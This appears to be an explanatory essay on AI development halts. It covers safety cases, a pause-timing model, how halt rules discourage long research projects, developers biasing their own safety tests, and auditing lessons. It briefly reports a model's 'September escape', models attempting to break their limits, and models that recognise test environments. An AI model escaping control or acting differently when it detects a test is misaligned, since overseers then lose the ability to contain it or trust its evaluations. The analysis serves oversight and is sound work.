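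By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and a safety review before each stage from research to release. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

The blogger thezvi thinks the proposal would be a big improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full, but doubts that it would be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would give the board and members of the technical staff a veto too. He would also count any attempt by a model to break its limits as an incident, even if the safeguards stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. He also worries about relying on a list of dangers. OpenAI's September safety case supports that worry, since it failed because the company had overlooked a gap in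 the handling of internet addresses.

A developer also needs to know when it must write a new safety case. On 30 November OpenAI suggested a common measure based on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. At the first agreed level, developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor their models. Monitoring is a sensible starting point because OpenAI finds that it gets harder as models improve. The measure has serious weaknesses. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

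### How much safety research a pause must produce

Some restart conditions can't be met in the time available, however good the tests are. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a regulator can promise to keep AI development within both a risk ceiling and a deadline. The risk ceiling is the highest rate of catastrophe from AI allowed in any month. The deadline is the most months late that any level of AI ability may arrive, and it is set so that a rival can't catch up.

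Gan models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The danger at any moment is:

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, h(F) is the danger from having that model, and the term with k(F) is the danger from moving to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. Halting capability research reduces the speed of progress to zero, but the danger from the existing model remains and falls only if safety research continues.

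The numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of a catastrophic loss of control. Gan allows a 12-month delay, for a total of 30 months, and sets the ceiling at about 0.049 a month for three companies combined.

Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from just operating the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling. To bring it down to the ceiling, S has to reach ln 57, or about 4.05. A laboratory that used all its computing power for safety research would raise S by 0.236 a month, so it would need at least 17.2 months. That fits into 30 months, but no plan can keep both promises if safety research is less than 17.2/30 = 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

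Gan then describes a plan that comes close to this limit. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its full-speed development path 12 months late. Because its computing power quadruples in that year, the laboratory needs only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, and can put the rest into safety. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, getting nothing for the first 30 months. It is not known whether any plan would work between 57% and 69%.

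These results depend on how much of the research on today's models still applies to stronger ones. The table shows the effect of a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves its capability research budget to safety. In some versions, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end because researchers have better models to study.

| Knowledge that survives to the final model | Growth in productivity | Best time to start the pause | Chance of catastrophe, down from 75% |
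|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | At once | 15% |
| All | Threefold | At once | 15% |
| Half | None | After 2.1 months | 31% |
| Half | Threefold | After 9.2 months | 27% |

If half the knowledge is lost, the pause prevents 44 percentage points of risk instead of 60. Delaying the pause until there are better models to study is worthwhile only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge would otherwise fade. The delay can also break the ceiling before the pause begins, which later research can't undo.

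In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the very start reduces the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing, the one exception to the rule that a pause is only as valuable as the knowledge it produces. Computing power grows during the pause, so the laboratory later passes through the dangerous levels faster and spends less time with each dangerous model. If the same pause starts after month 12.8 and researchers learn nothing, it raises the risk because the laboratory waits with a model that is already dangerous.

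In Gan's model, a developer that resumes work on a fixed date knows how long the delay will be, but the risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. If the restart condition is a result instead, and work resumes only as fast as the ceiling allows, the risk is limited but the delay grows as research productivity falls. The delay is 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. A developer with a strict restart condition and slow safety research could stay halted for years.

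Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so these figures are illustrations, not predictions. The 75% is also high compared with the medians of 5% to 10% that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers. He finds that a lower figure leaves the required productivity unchanged, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling stayed the same and the full-speed risk were 10%, a rough calculation from his formula suggests that the minimum time for safety research would drop from 17 months to about six. Risk can also accumulate to a high total under a monthly ceiling. A hazard that stayed at Gan's ceiling for the full 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, although his plans stay well below the ceiling most of the time.

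### The jump after a pause

Critics of pauses worry that developers will make up the lost progress suddenly when a halt ends. Chips and data centres keep accumulating while training is halted, and a developer that then uses all of them can advance much faster than before. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to such a jump, and Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause can backfire.

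The longer the halt, the bigger the jump. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and research speed grows with its square root. After an 11-day halt like OpenAI's, a developer would have about 4% more computing power and could work 2% faster. After six weeks, the figures would be 17% and 8%. After a year, it would have four times the computing power and could work twice as fast. The worry therefore hardly applies to the halts of 2026, but it is a serious objection to a pause of a year or more.

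Gan's finding that faster progress after an early pause reduces the risk seems to contradict the critics because it assumes that each step to a stronger AI model is equally dangerous whether the developer takes it in a week or a month. Critics think that rushed steps are more dangerous, and Gan agrees that the pause could add risk if they are. The critics have good reason to think so. If review points stay a month apart and progress doubles in speed, the AI model improves twice as much between tests, and the old safety margin may no longer be large enough.

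The developer can avoid the jump by limiting its pace after the restart. In Gan's plan, it keeps to the original pace by using only an eighth of its computing power for capability research. The restart condition has to include such a limit, because a developer that has just lost a year to its rivals will want to catch up.

Amodei would rather slow development down than stop it. He considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A steady slowdown leaves less computing power unused, but it depends on productive safety research. Gan calculates that if such research achieved nothing, limiting capability research to about 8% of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points,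 because the laboratory would spend longer at every dangerous level.

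## What a halt rule does to long-horizon research

Rules for halting and restarting work also influence which projects researchers start. Long-horizon research produces useful results only after many review points, and any of them can produce a false halt. A researcher who knows this has a reason to choose a shorter project.

Suppose each review has a 5% chance of a false halt that ends the project. A safe project survives n independent reviews with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 90% for two reviews and 54% for twelve. To have the same expected value, a project with twelve reviews has to be worth 0.9025/0.5404 = 1.67 times as much as one with two. If the chance of a false halt is 10% per review, it has to be worth 2.9 times as much. In the main example from the section on costs, where the best threshold halts 27% of safe models, it has to be worth more than 20 times as much.

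These figures compare only payoffs, but a project that ends early also stops costing money. If the developer pays one instalment before each review, a twelve-review project must return 12 instalments to break even when there are no halts. With a 5% chance of a false halt at each review, it must return 17, or 42% more. For a two-review project, the increase is only 8%. Counting costs therefore reduces the penalty on long projects, but it is still large.

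Long projects have more reviews, and so more chances of being halted by mistake. A developer could remove this penalty by giving every project the same total allowance for false halts and dividing it among the project's reviews. Each review of a long project would then have a smaller allowance, so it would miss dangerous models more often.

### When a halt delays a project instead of ending it

If a false halt occurs with probability f at each review and destroys only a share c of a project's value, each review multiplies the project's expected value by 1 − fc. A twelve-review project must therefore be worth 1/(1 − fc)¹⁰ times as much as a two-review project, before accounting for false halts, to have the same expected value.

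| Share of the value that a false halt destroys | Required ratio at 5% per review | Required ratio at 10% per review |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.67 | 2.87 |
| Half | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 |

A delay reduces a finding's value more if the finding goes out of date quickly. A three-month halt reduces the value by about 5% if the finding loses 20% of its value each year, and by about 16% if it loses half. Research on AI models tends to go out of date quickly because the next model may behave differently.

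Most of the halts of 2026 delayed work without ending it, so the lower rows of the table are closer to what happened. The exceptions were GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release, and the model involved in the September escape, which OpenAI said it would not train further. A grace period also helps long projects if it turns some endings into delays. But a delay can indirectly end a project, for example if the team loses its computing time to other teams while waiting.

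### Projects whose scores get worse first

The calculation so far assumes that a safe project has the same chance of a false halt at every review. Some projects' results look worse for a while although the danger hasn't increased, and these projects are the most likely to be falsely halted. In the precise test from the section on costs, a threshold of 1.64 gives the 5% false-halt rate. If a safe project's average score rises from 0 to 1 for three of its twelve reviews, its chance of a false halt at each of those three is about 26%. Its chance of passing all twelve falls from 54% to 25%, and it has to be worth about 3.5 times as much as a two-review project.

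Some safety research can move test results closer to a halt threshold. OpenAI says it is training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. A model that starts to admit its shortcuts may show more misconduct in tests that rely on its own reports, even if it takes fewer shortcuts than before. Making a test environment more realistic may also worsen results, because models that used to recognise the test no longer do. Improved elicitation raises capability scores without changing the model that users get. Researchers who build a reference model with a dangerous ability, to check whether their testers can find it, cross a capability threshold on purpose.

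A developer can protect such work by announcing the expected rise in advance and running the model in isolation, with few permissions. The exception shouldn't cover dangerous capabilities, because a reference model that can write working exploits is as dangerous as any other model with that ability if it gets out.

### The shift towards steady scores

Researchers can also respond to a halt rule by choosing projects whose scores vary little. Suppose two safe projects face the same threshold of 1.64 and both average 0, but one has scores with a standard deviation of 1 and the other 0.7. The steadier project has a 0.9% chance of a false halt at each review instead of 5%, so it survives twelve reviews 89% of the time instead of 54%. A researcher would prefer it even if it were worth only a little over 60% as much.

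Company managers face a similar temptation when investors watch quarterly profits. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) cites a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal in which most financial executives said they would give up a profitable project to avoid missing the current quarter's earnings forecast. It also cites evidence that senior managers in conglomerates avoid novel projects because headquarters may move their resources elsewhere after a failure.

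Telling people that failure is acceptable may not be enough to get them to take risks. Bank of America once used 25 branches to test new services and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year, only 10% of the experiments failed. The team's leader explained that too many failures would have kept the rest of the bank from accepting the team. The bank's executives considered raising the target to 40%.

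A preference for steady scores is partly useful in AI development. If researchers change a model in small steps, reviewers can detect a dangerous change sooner and trace its cause more easily. But scores can also stay steady because researchers avoid the hard questions, or because a test no longer responds to changes in the model. A researcher who abandons a promising but erratic method of controlling models to make small improvements to an old one will trigger fewer alarms, but may leave the more important problem unsolved.

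### Rewards for early failure

Manso models how to pay someone to try new methods. In each of two periods, a worker can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, try a new one with an unknown chance, or do nothing useful. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but an early success shows that it is better than the conventional one.

Whether a new method is worth trying can depend on what happens after a failure. In an invented example, a worker has two attempts at a task. The conventional method works half the time, and there is a 36% chance that the new method always works and a 64% chance that it never does. Using the conventional method twice yields one success on average. Trying the new method and going back to the old one after a failure yields 0.36 × 2 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 1.04 successes, so the new method is worth trying. If the first failure ends the job, however,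 the new method yields only 0.72 successes on average and the conventional one yields 0.75, so the worker does better with the conventional method.

In Manso's model, the best contract for encouraging new methods pays nothing for an early success, because the conventional method is more likely to produce one. It pays for success in the second period, including success after an initial failure. When a new approach is especially likely to fail at first, the contract may also pay for that failure. Short-term contracts can't achieve the same result as cheaply, and under some conditions they can't get the worker to experiment.

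In the model, termination is still useful because it discourages workers from doing nothing. Whether it helps or harms innovation depends on whether workers are more tempted to do nothing or to use the conventional method. Workers also need prompt feedback to know when to abandon the new method, but the best contract does not punish them based on that feedback.

An AI developer can follow this advice only in part, because it has to stop dangerous work. A bad safety result may mean harm to people outside the company, whereas failure in Manso's model hurts only the employer. But the developer can stop an AI model's activity without cutting the team's budget or pay. Promising to keep funding the researchers during a halt would preserve much of their incentive to attempt long projects, if they believe the promise.

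The best-known evidence comes from a 2011 study in which Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funded people instead of projects, for five years at a time. Its first review was fairly lenient, and scientists who lost their place received two more years of reduced funding. Standard National Institutes of Health grants typically ran for three years, were tied to a particular project and stopped if the agency did not renew them.

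The study followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s and compared them with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The researchers weighted the comparison group to resemble the appointed scientists and tracked changes in each group's output. They estimated that the institute's programme raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The appointed scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that attracted fewer citations than their least-cited earlier work.

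One would expect both more hits and more flops if tolerance encourages people to take risks. But the scientists were not randomly assigned, and the institute may have picked people who were about to do their best work. Its funding was also more generous and came with feedback from leading researchers, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from the longer horizon.

Manso cites other studies with similar findings. Innovation is higher in countries whose bankruptcy laws are easier on debtors and in start-ups whose investors tolerate failure. A laboratory experiment, which is less prone to selection bias, also found that payment schemes that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success encouraged innovation. None of these studies involved work that could seriously harm outsiders. They support the claim that harsh early reviews discourage exploration, but they can't show how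 much exploration a developer of dangerous models should want.

### Investors who withdraw too early

Financial markets offer an example of a sound long-term position with bad early results. Arbitrageurs are specialised traders who buy assets priced below their true value and wait for the price to recover. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) points out that they mostly do this with other people's money. Their investors can't easily judge the strategy, so they judge the trader by recent returns and may withdraw their money after a loss.

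In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a fund that takes a loss is left with its starting money minus *a* times the loss. If *a* is 1, the fund loses only what it lost on the trade, and if *a* is larger, investors also take money out. Suppose a fund invests 100 in an asset priced at 80 but worth 100. The price falls to 60, a loss of 25%, and then rises to 100.

| Investors' reaction | Money in the fund after the fall | Investors' total after the recovery |
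|---|---|---|
| No withdrawals (a = 1) | 75 | 125 |
| Moderate withdrawals (a = 2) | 50 | 108 |
| Heavy withdrawals (a = 3) | 25 | 92 |

The totals include the money that investors withdrew. When withdrawals are heavy, investors lose money on a position that was right from the start, because the fund has to sell most of it when its price is lowest. This happens even without borrowing, although borrowing would make it worse. Traders who expect such withdrawals may invest less, much as a researcher who expects false halts may avoid long projects.

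Hedge funds that limit withdrawals by contract recover faster after a bad year and have more volatile returns, which suggests that their managers can hold riskier positions. Economists estimate that without such contracts, the average new manager gives up about 1.7 percentage points of expected return to build a reputation, and that well-designed limits would reduce that loss to about 0.8 points.

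The comparison with AI supports commitments of money and computing time that continue after a bad result, but it doesn't justify ignoring the result. The example assumes a true value of 100, whereas investors in real funds, like developers whose model has failed a safety test, have to consider that the pessimists may be right.

### What theory says about rules for AI

Halt rules can discourage useful research, and some economists have asked whether a safety rule can even make the product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Each can add some safety at its own expense, and the two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

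Here is a simple version with invented numbers. Each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays the square of the amount it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.5 units, so the product's safety is 1 and each company nets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.8. The general-purpose developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.8 alone, so the rule reduces the product's safety from 1 to 0.8. The developer then earns 0.8, more than before, while the specialist's profit drops to 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16.

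A stronger rule that covers both companies has the opposite effect. If the developer must provide a safety level of 1 and the specialist must raise it to 2, each adds 1 unit and earns 2 − 1 = 1. The product is twice as safe as without a rule, and both companies are better off, because each can count on the other's effort.

The model doesn't include tests, noise or halts, so it doesn't directly show where to put a halt threshold. It does suggest a risk in checking safety only just before release. The team that trains an AI system might leave the safety work to the team that prepares it for customers, and long-term research on safer training would lose support. Review points during training would make it harder for the training team to hand off that work.

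The backfiring result also depends on how the economic model describes the market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider and several competing companies that use its AI model, and doesn't find the effect. Minimum safety levels raise safety investment whether they apply to the provider or to its customers. But strict rules also cut profits, and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy considers only errors with limited impact, such as bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot, not catastrophic risks. Regulators therefore shouldn't assume that a weak rule will backfire, but they have reason to check who could reduce their effort in response.

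Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a problem closer to halting. A developer learns privately about a technology's dangers as it works and decides after each step whether to continue. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, or how fast, so it looks for the rule that gives the best result in the worst case.

That rule has a fixed fee at the start, no extra charge for further research up to a set limit, and a hard stop at the limit. Before the limit, nothing distorts the developer's response to new evidence. In the model, the developer always wants to go further than the regulator does, so if the developer becomes pessimistic enough to stop by itself, the regulator would want it to stop too.

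The hard limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which the developer is confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same evidence, would stop. In the earlier cost example, the public would want a halt once the chance of danger passed 4.8%, but a developer that bears only a tenth of the harm from a missed halt would continue until the chance reached 33%. Long periods without an accident can keep the estimated chance between those two thresholds, because each month without one makes the technology look a little safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a hard limit, for example with a steady tax on research, the regulator's worst-case losses can grow without bound.

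For long-horizon research, this rule has a clear advantage over frequent noisy tests that can each end a project, because researchers know where the limit is and can plan up to it without fear of a false halt. But projects that need to go past the limit can't finish, however safe they are. Koh and Sanguanmoo would let the regulator move the limit as it learns, but only in response to its own beliefs about safety, so a regulator that wants to allow longer projects needs enough expertise to form those beliefs. The model also doesn't cover dangers that appear before the limit and that the developer ignores, so halt thresholds based on tests are still needed for these dangers.

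### Evidence from AI laboratories

No published study seems to have examined how halts have changed which research projects an AI company chooses, and there have been few cases to examine. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI's August slowdown may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

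OpenAI's statements about cost and delay show that the halts affected research, but not which projects they affected most. Safety and alignment work was delayed less than other research because OpenAI moved it to secure environments first. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI says it strengthened alignment training as well as security during its two-week pause.

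This is weak evidence that a halt can favour safety research, at least for a few weeks. OpenAI had just suffered a serious security incident and might have moved people and computing power to safety even without a halt. The company also hasn't said whether researchers dropped long projects, split them into shorter ones or simply waited.

OpenAI has the data for a better answer. Its 30-minute rule covers training and evaluations with tools only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company could compare projects that use models just above and just below that level, before and after the rule began. If researchers avoid long projects because of halts, the planned length of new projects should fall more above that level than below it. Researchers could also move long projects to weaker models, which would exaggerate the difference, so OpenAI would need to track those moves.

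### When discouraging long projects is the purpose

Long projects may deserve more scrutiny because they have more chances to produce a dangerous model. Suppose a project has a 2% chance of producing one at each stage between reviews. The chance is then 4% over two stages and 22% over twelve. The premium of 1.67 is a bias only against long projects that are as safe as short ones, and when danger builds up with every stage, part of the premium reflects the higher risk.

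The length of a project is a poor guide to its danger. A three-year study of how an old model represents facts adds little risk in any month, while a two-week training run may produce a much more capable model. A developer can therefore schedule reviews according to growth in capability or permissions instead of the calendar. The study would then have few reviews, and the training run might have several.

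A halt rule also rewards work that makes halts less likely. The twelve-review project discussed earlier, with a 5% chance of a halt at each review, has a 54% chance of finishing. If early safety work lowers the chance of a halt to 2% per review, the chance of finishing rises to 78%. That work would be worth up to about 24% of the project's value. For a two-review project, the same improvement would be worth only about 6%. So while a halt rule makes long projects less attractive, it gives people who still pursue them more reason to invest in safety at the start.

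The reward for safety work depends on whether researchers expect the developer to follow its halt rule. If they think it will ignore half of all crossed thresholds, the chance of a halt is 2.5% without the safety work and 1% with it. The work is then worth about 15% of the project's value instead of 24%.

Companies seem to see an advantage in avoiding halts. When OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that may require one. A developer that can continue while a rival has to stop gains time and customers, so it benefits from having done safety work earlier. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this claim about its guardrails. Axios noted in the same article that every major AI laboratory had recently reported cyber incidents, and Anthropic later disclosed a month-long training pause of its own.

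Developers have the same incentive to do anything else that prevents a halt. A developer that writes its own tests can raise its survival rate by making them easier, which usually takes far less work than making the model safer.

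## Tests run by the developer itself

Developers design, run or interpret most safety evaluations themselves, although a bad result could stop their own work. A developer makes dozens of small decisions between planning a test and acting on the result. If it settles the doubtful ones in its own favour, it biases the result away from the halt threshold even without cheating, and more testing won't average out that bias.

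### From the choice of tests to the verdict

The bias can start when the developer decides which dangers to look for, because a model can't cross a threshold for a danger that nobody tests for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compares the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nine of the twelve monitor only two to four kinds of danger, and most don't explain why they leave out the others.

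A developer's choice of tasks can bias the score even when the choice is well founded. OpenAI had good reason to test Astra on recently disclosed software flaws, but this probably made the test harder than a random sample of known flaws would have, and an outsider who sees only the score can't tell how much harder.

The developer also decides how much effort to put into elicitation, and it pays for weeks of extra fine-tuning that may lead it to halt development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. This is the cautious reading, but it leaves open how far above that bound the model's real ability lies. Five of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed don't mention matching the effort of real attackers.

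The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing any one test, and the developer prepares five variants of the test with different instructions, tools or scoring rules. If the variants are independent, the model fails all five with probability 0.8⁵ = 33%, so it passes at least one 67% of the time. Variants that share tasks are not independent, and the model's chance of passing at least one is then between 20% and 67%. To keep that chance at 20% with five independent variants, the developer would have to make each one strict enough that a dangerous model passes it only 4.4% of the time.

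Reporting only the best result also makes a pass much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a safe model passes any one test 80% of the time, and one model in ten is dangerous. If the developer runs one test, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 10% to 2.7%. If it runs five and reports the best, a pass lowers the probability only to about 7%, because a safe model almost always passes at least one of the five and a dangerous model usually does too.

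A developer's own tests can be biased toward good results without anyone planning it. A team that gets a bad result looks for mistakes in the set-up, corrects them and tests again, but it has less reason to look for mistakes after a good result. METR published its estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon under all three scoring rules, but a developer with the same data could have published only the lowest estimate.

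The developer also decides what counts as a success. In the hypothetical test with 20 software flaws and a halt threshold of 12, a model that can exploit 80% of such flaws has a 1% chance of staying below the threshold. If reviewers disallow one in eight of its successes, perhaps because an exploit worked only some of the time, that chance rises to 11%. If they disallow one in four, it rises to 40%.

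OpenAI fixes in advance the levels of performance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. It then considers other evidence, such as attacks by human experts and doubts about the test's method, and makes a "holistic judgment". This discretion can lead to more halts or fewer. OpenAI has used it to treat models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, but its leaders could also use it to discount an alarming score. One way to check for bias would be to compare how often doubts about the method have led the company to discount reassuring results and alarming ones.

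Small biases add up. In the precise test from the section on costs, safe models score 0 on average, dangerous ones score 2, and the developer halts above 0.60. Suppose the developer's choice of tasks, weak elicitation and generous scoring each lower every score by 0.25, and the developer also raises the threshold by 0.25.

| | No bias | One of the four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 8% | 13% | 34% |
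| Safe models halted | 27% | 20% | 5% |
| Halts per 1,000 models | 339 | 265 | 115 |

If a missed halt does 20 times as much harm as a false one, the average loss per model has risen from 0.41 to 0.74. The developer may still see this as progress, because false halts have become rare.

### Rewriting the threshold

A developer can also change a threshold after seeing a result. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations, and in August it published a final framework that removed those thresholds. The timing doesn't prove that Grok 4's results caused the change. But Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had also replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and no longer promised outside tests of its safeguards.

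Google DeepMind also made its thresholds less precise. One version of its framework treated an AI's ability to speed up AI research as dangerous if the acceleration was substantial, for example double the rates of 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped that example.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. Hubinger had defended an earlier version in 2023 as a pause with conditions. In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3, which removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic explained this change at length, while xAI and Google DeepMind did not do so for theirs. Outsiders can dispute Anthropic's reasons, but they can no longer hold it to the commitment. The company still halted some of its work later in 2026, but such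 halts are now optional.

OpenAI kept its commitment to halt at the Critical level, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

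The last condition limits how far one company can lower its standards, but standards can still fall across the industry. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attacks and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 95%. If OpenAI then lowered its own standard to 96%, four times as many attacks would succeed against its model, although its safeguards would still be stronger than the rival's. Other developers with similar clauses could then lower their standards too.

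Clauses that tie a developer's safety requirements to its competitors' behavior are common. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, provided that it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's newer framework allows it to compare a model's added risk with that of competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it can cease to apply when a rival releases a similar model.

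The argument for these clauses is that a careful developer gains little by holding back a model when an equally dangerous one is already available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. This is a reasonable argument for letting developers adapt their thresholds, but it gives little support for letting a company that profits from the change decide whether the conditions for it have been met.

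### How twelve developers scored on halts

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the developer has a clear policy to stop development if it can't achieve the necessary safeguards, and to resume only once it can.

| Score for the halt commitment | Developers |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI |
| 25% | G42, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic |
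| 10% | Google DeepMind, Naver |
| 0% | Cohere |

A score of 50% means a framework addresses the criterion moderately but leaves important gaps. OpenAI promised to halt development at its Critical threshold but did not cover withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic's 50% is for version 2.2 of its framework, so removing its pause commitment would presumably lower the score.

The scores involve judgement. xAI scored as high as OpenAI, although xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system under certain conditions. SaferAI, which carried out the assessment, disclosed that it had also helped write G42's framework. Several researchers reviewed the scores and published their reasons, so readers can check them.

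The assessment covers only what companies wrote, so a score doesn't show whether a developer would follow its framework or how readily it would halt. Low scores are still a problfor outsiders, who can't tell whether a company has broken a vague promise. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, so many developers could improve by copying their competitors.

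Checks on self-run tests were particularly weak. All twelve developers scored 0% on a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Seven scored 0% on internal audits of AI risk. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but these would cover only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the results were right. OpenAI did better on oversight by its board, which can reverse decisions by the company's leaders.

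### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Hiring an outsider doesn't remove the bias if the outsider depends on the company. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit yearly audits, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000. Many auditors apparently skipped some of the required measurements.

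The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 factories and randomly assigned about half to a new system for two years, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Independent engineers measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
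4. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more. The best half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the worst quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of factories under the old system. They found that 29% of the ordinary audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, which was less likely to attract attention than a very clean result. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

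Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and the dirtiest factories had cut their emissions most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those factories, so they faced the greatest risk from accurate reports.

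Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They give non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, and they argue that the changes depended on one another. For example, randomly assigned auditors couldn't afford to take the measurements without adequate pay, and better-paid auditors could still take bribes if no one rechecked their work. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's regulator began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015.

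AI evaluations could use the same kind of repeat check. If an evaluator falsifies ten results and a second team repeats a random 20% of all the evaluator's results, the team has an 89% chance of repeating at least one of the falsified ones. A stored AI model is in one way easier to check than a factory, because the second team can test exactly the same model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

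Other parts of the Gujarat experiment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, standard instruments and dozens of audit firms. Few AI evaluators have the necessary skills, so random assignment might mean choosing between two or three. There are also too few frontier models to tell whether suspiciously many results fall just short of a threshold. The experiment is strong evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid can corrupt an audit, but weaker evidence that fixing this would be enough to make AI audits reliable.

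### Tests that keep weak applicants away

A regulator can also make a test so demanding that companies with bad products don't apply. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with drug trials. A trial costs $10 million. The regulator approves 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones, and each company knows which kind it has.

If a trial costs $10 million and wrongly passes 5% of ineffective drugs, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million by running it when approval is worth $100 million. The company doesn't apply, so every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million and applies. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.5% makes these applications unprofitable again.

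In general, a company with a bad product stays away when:

chance of passing × value of approval < cost of the test

If a test costs an applicant $10 million and passing it gives access to a market worth $1 billion, the test must pass fewer than 1% of bad products. Otherwise, applicants can expect to profit from submitting them. The error rate a regulator can accept depends on what applicants stand to gain, so a fixed standard, such as 5%, that works for a small market can fail for a large one.

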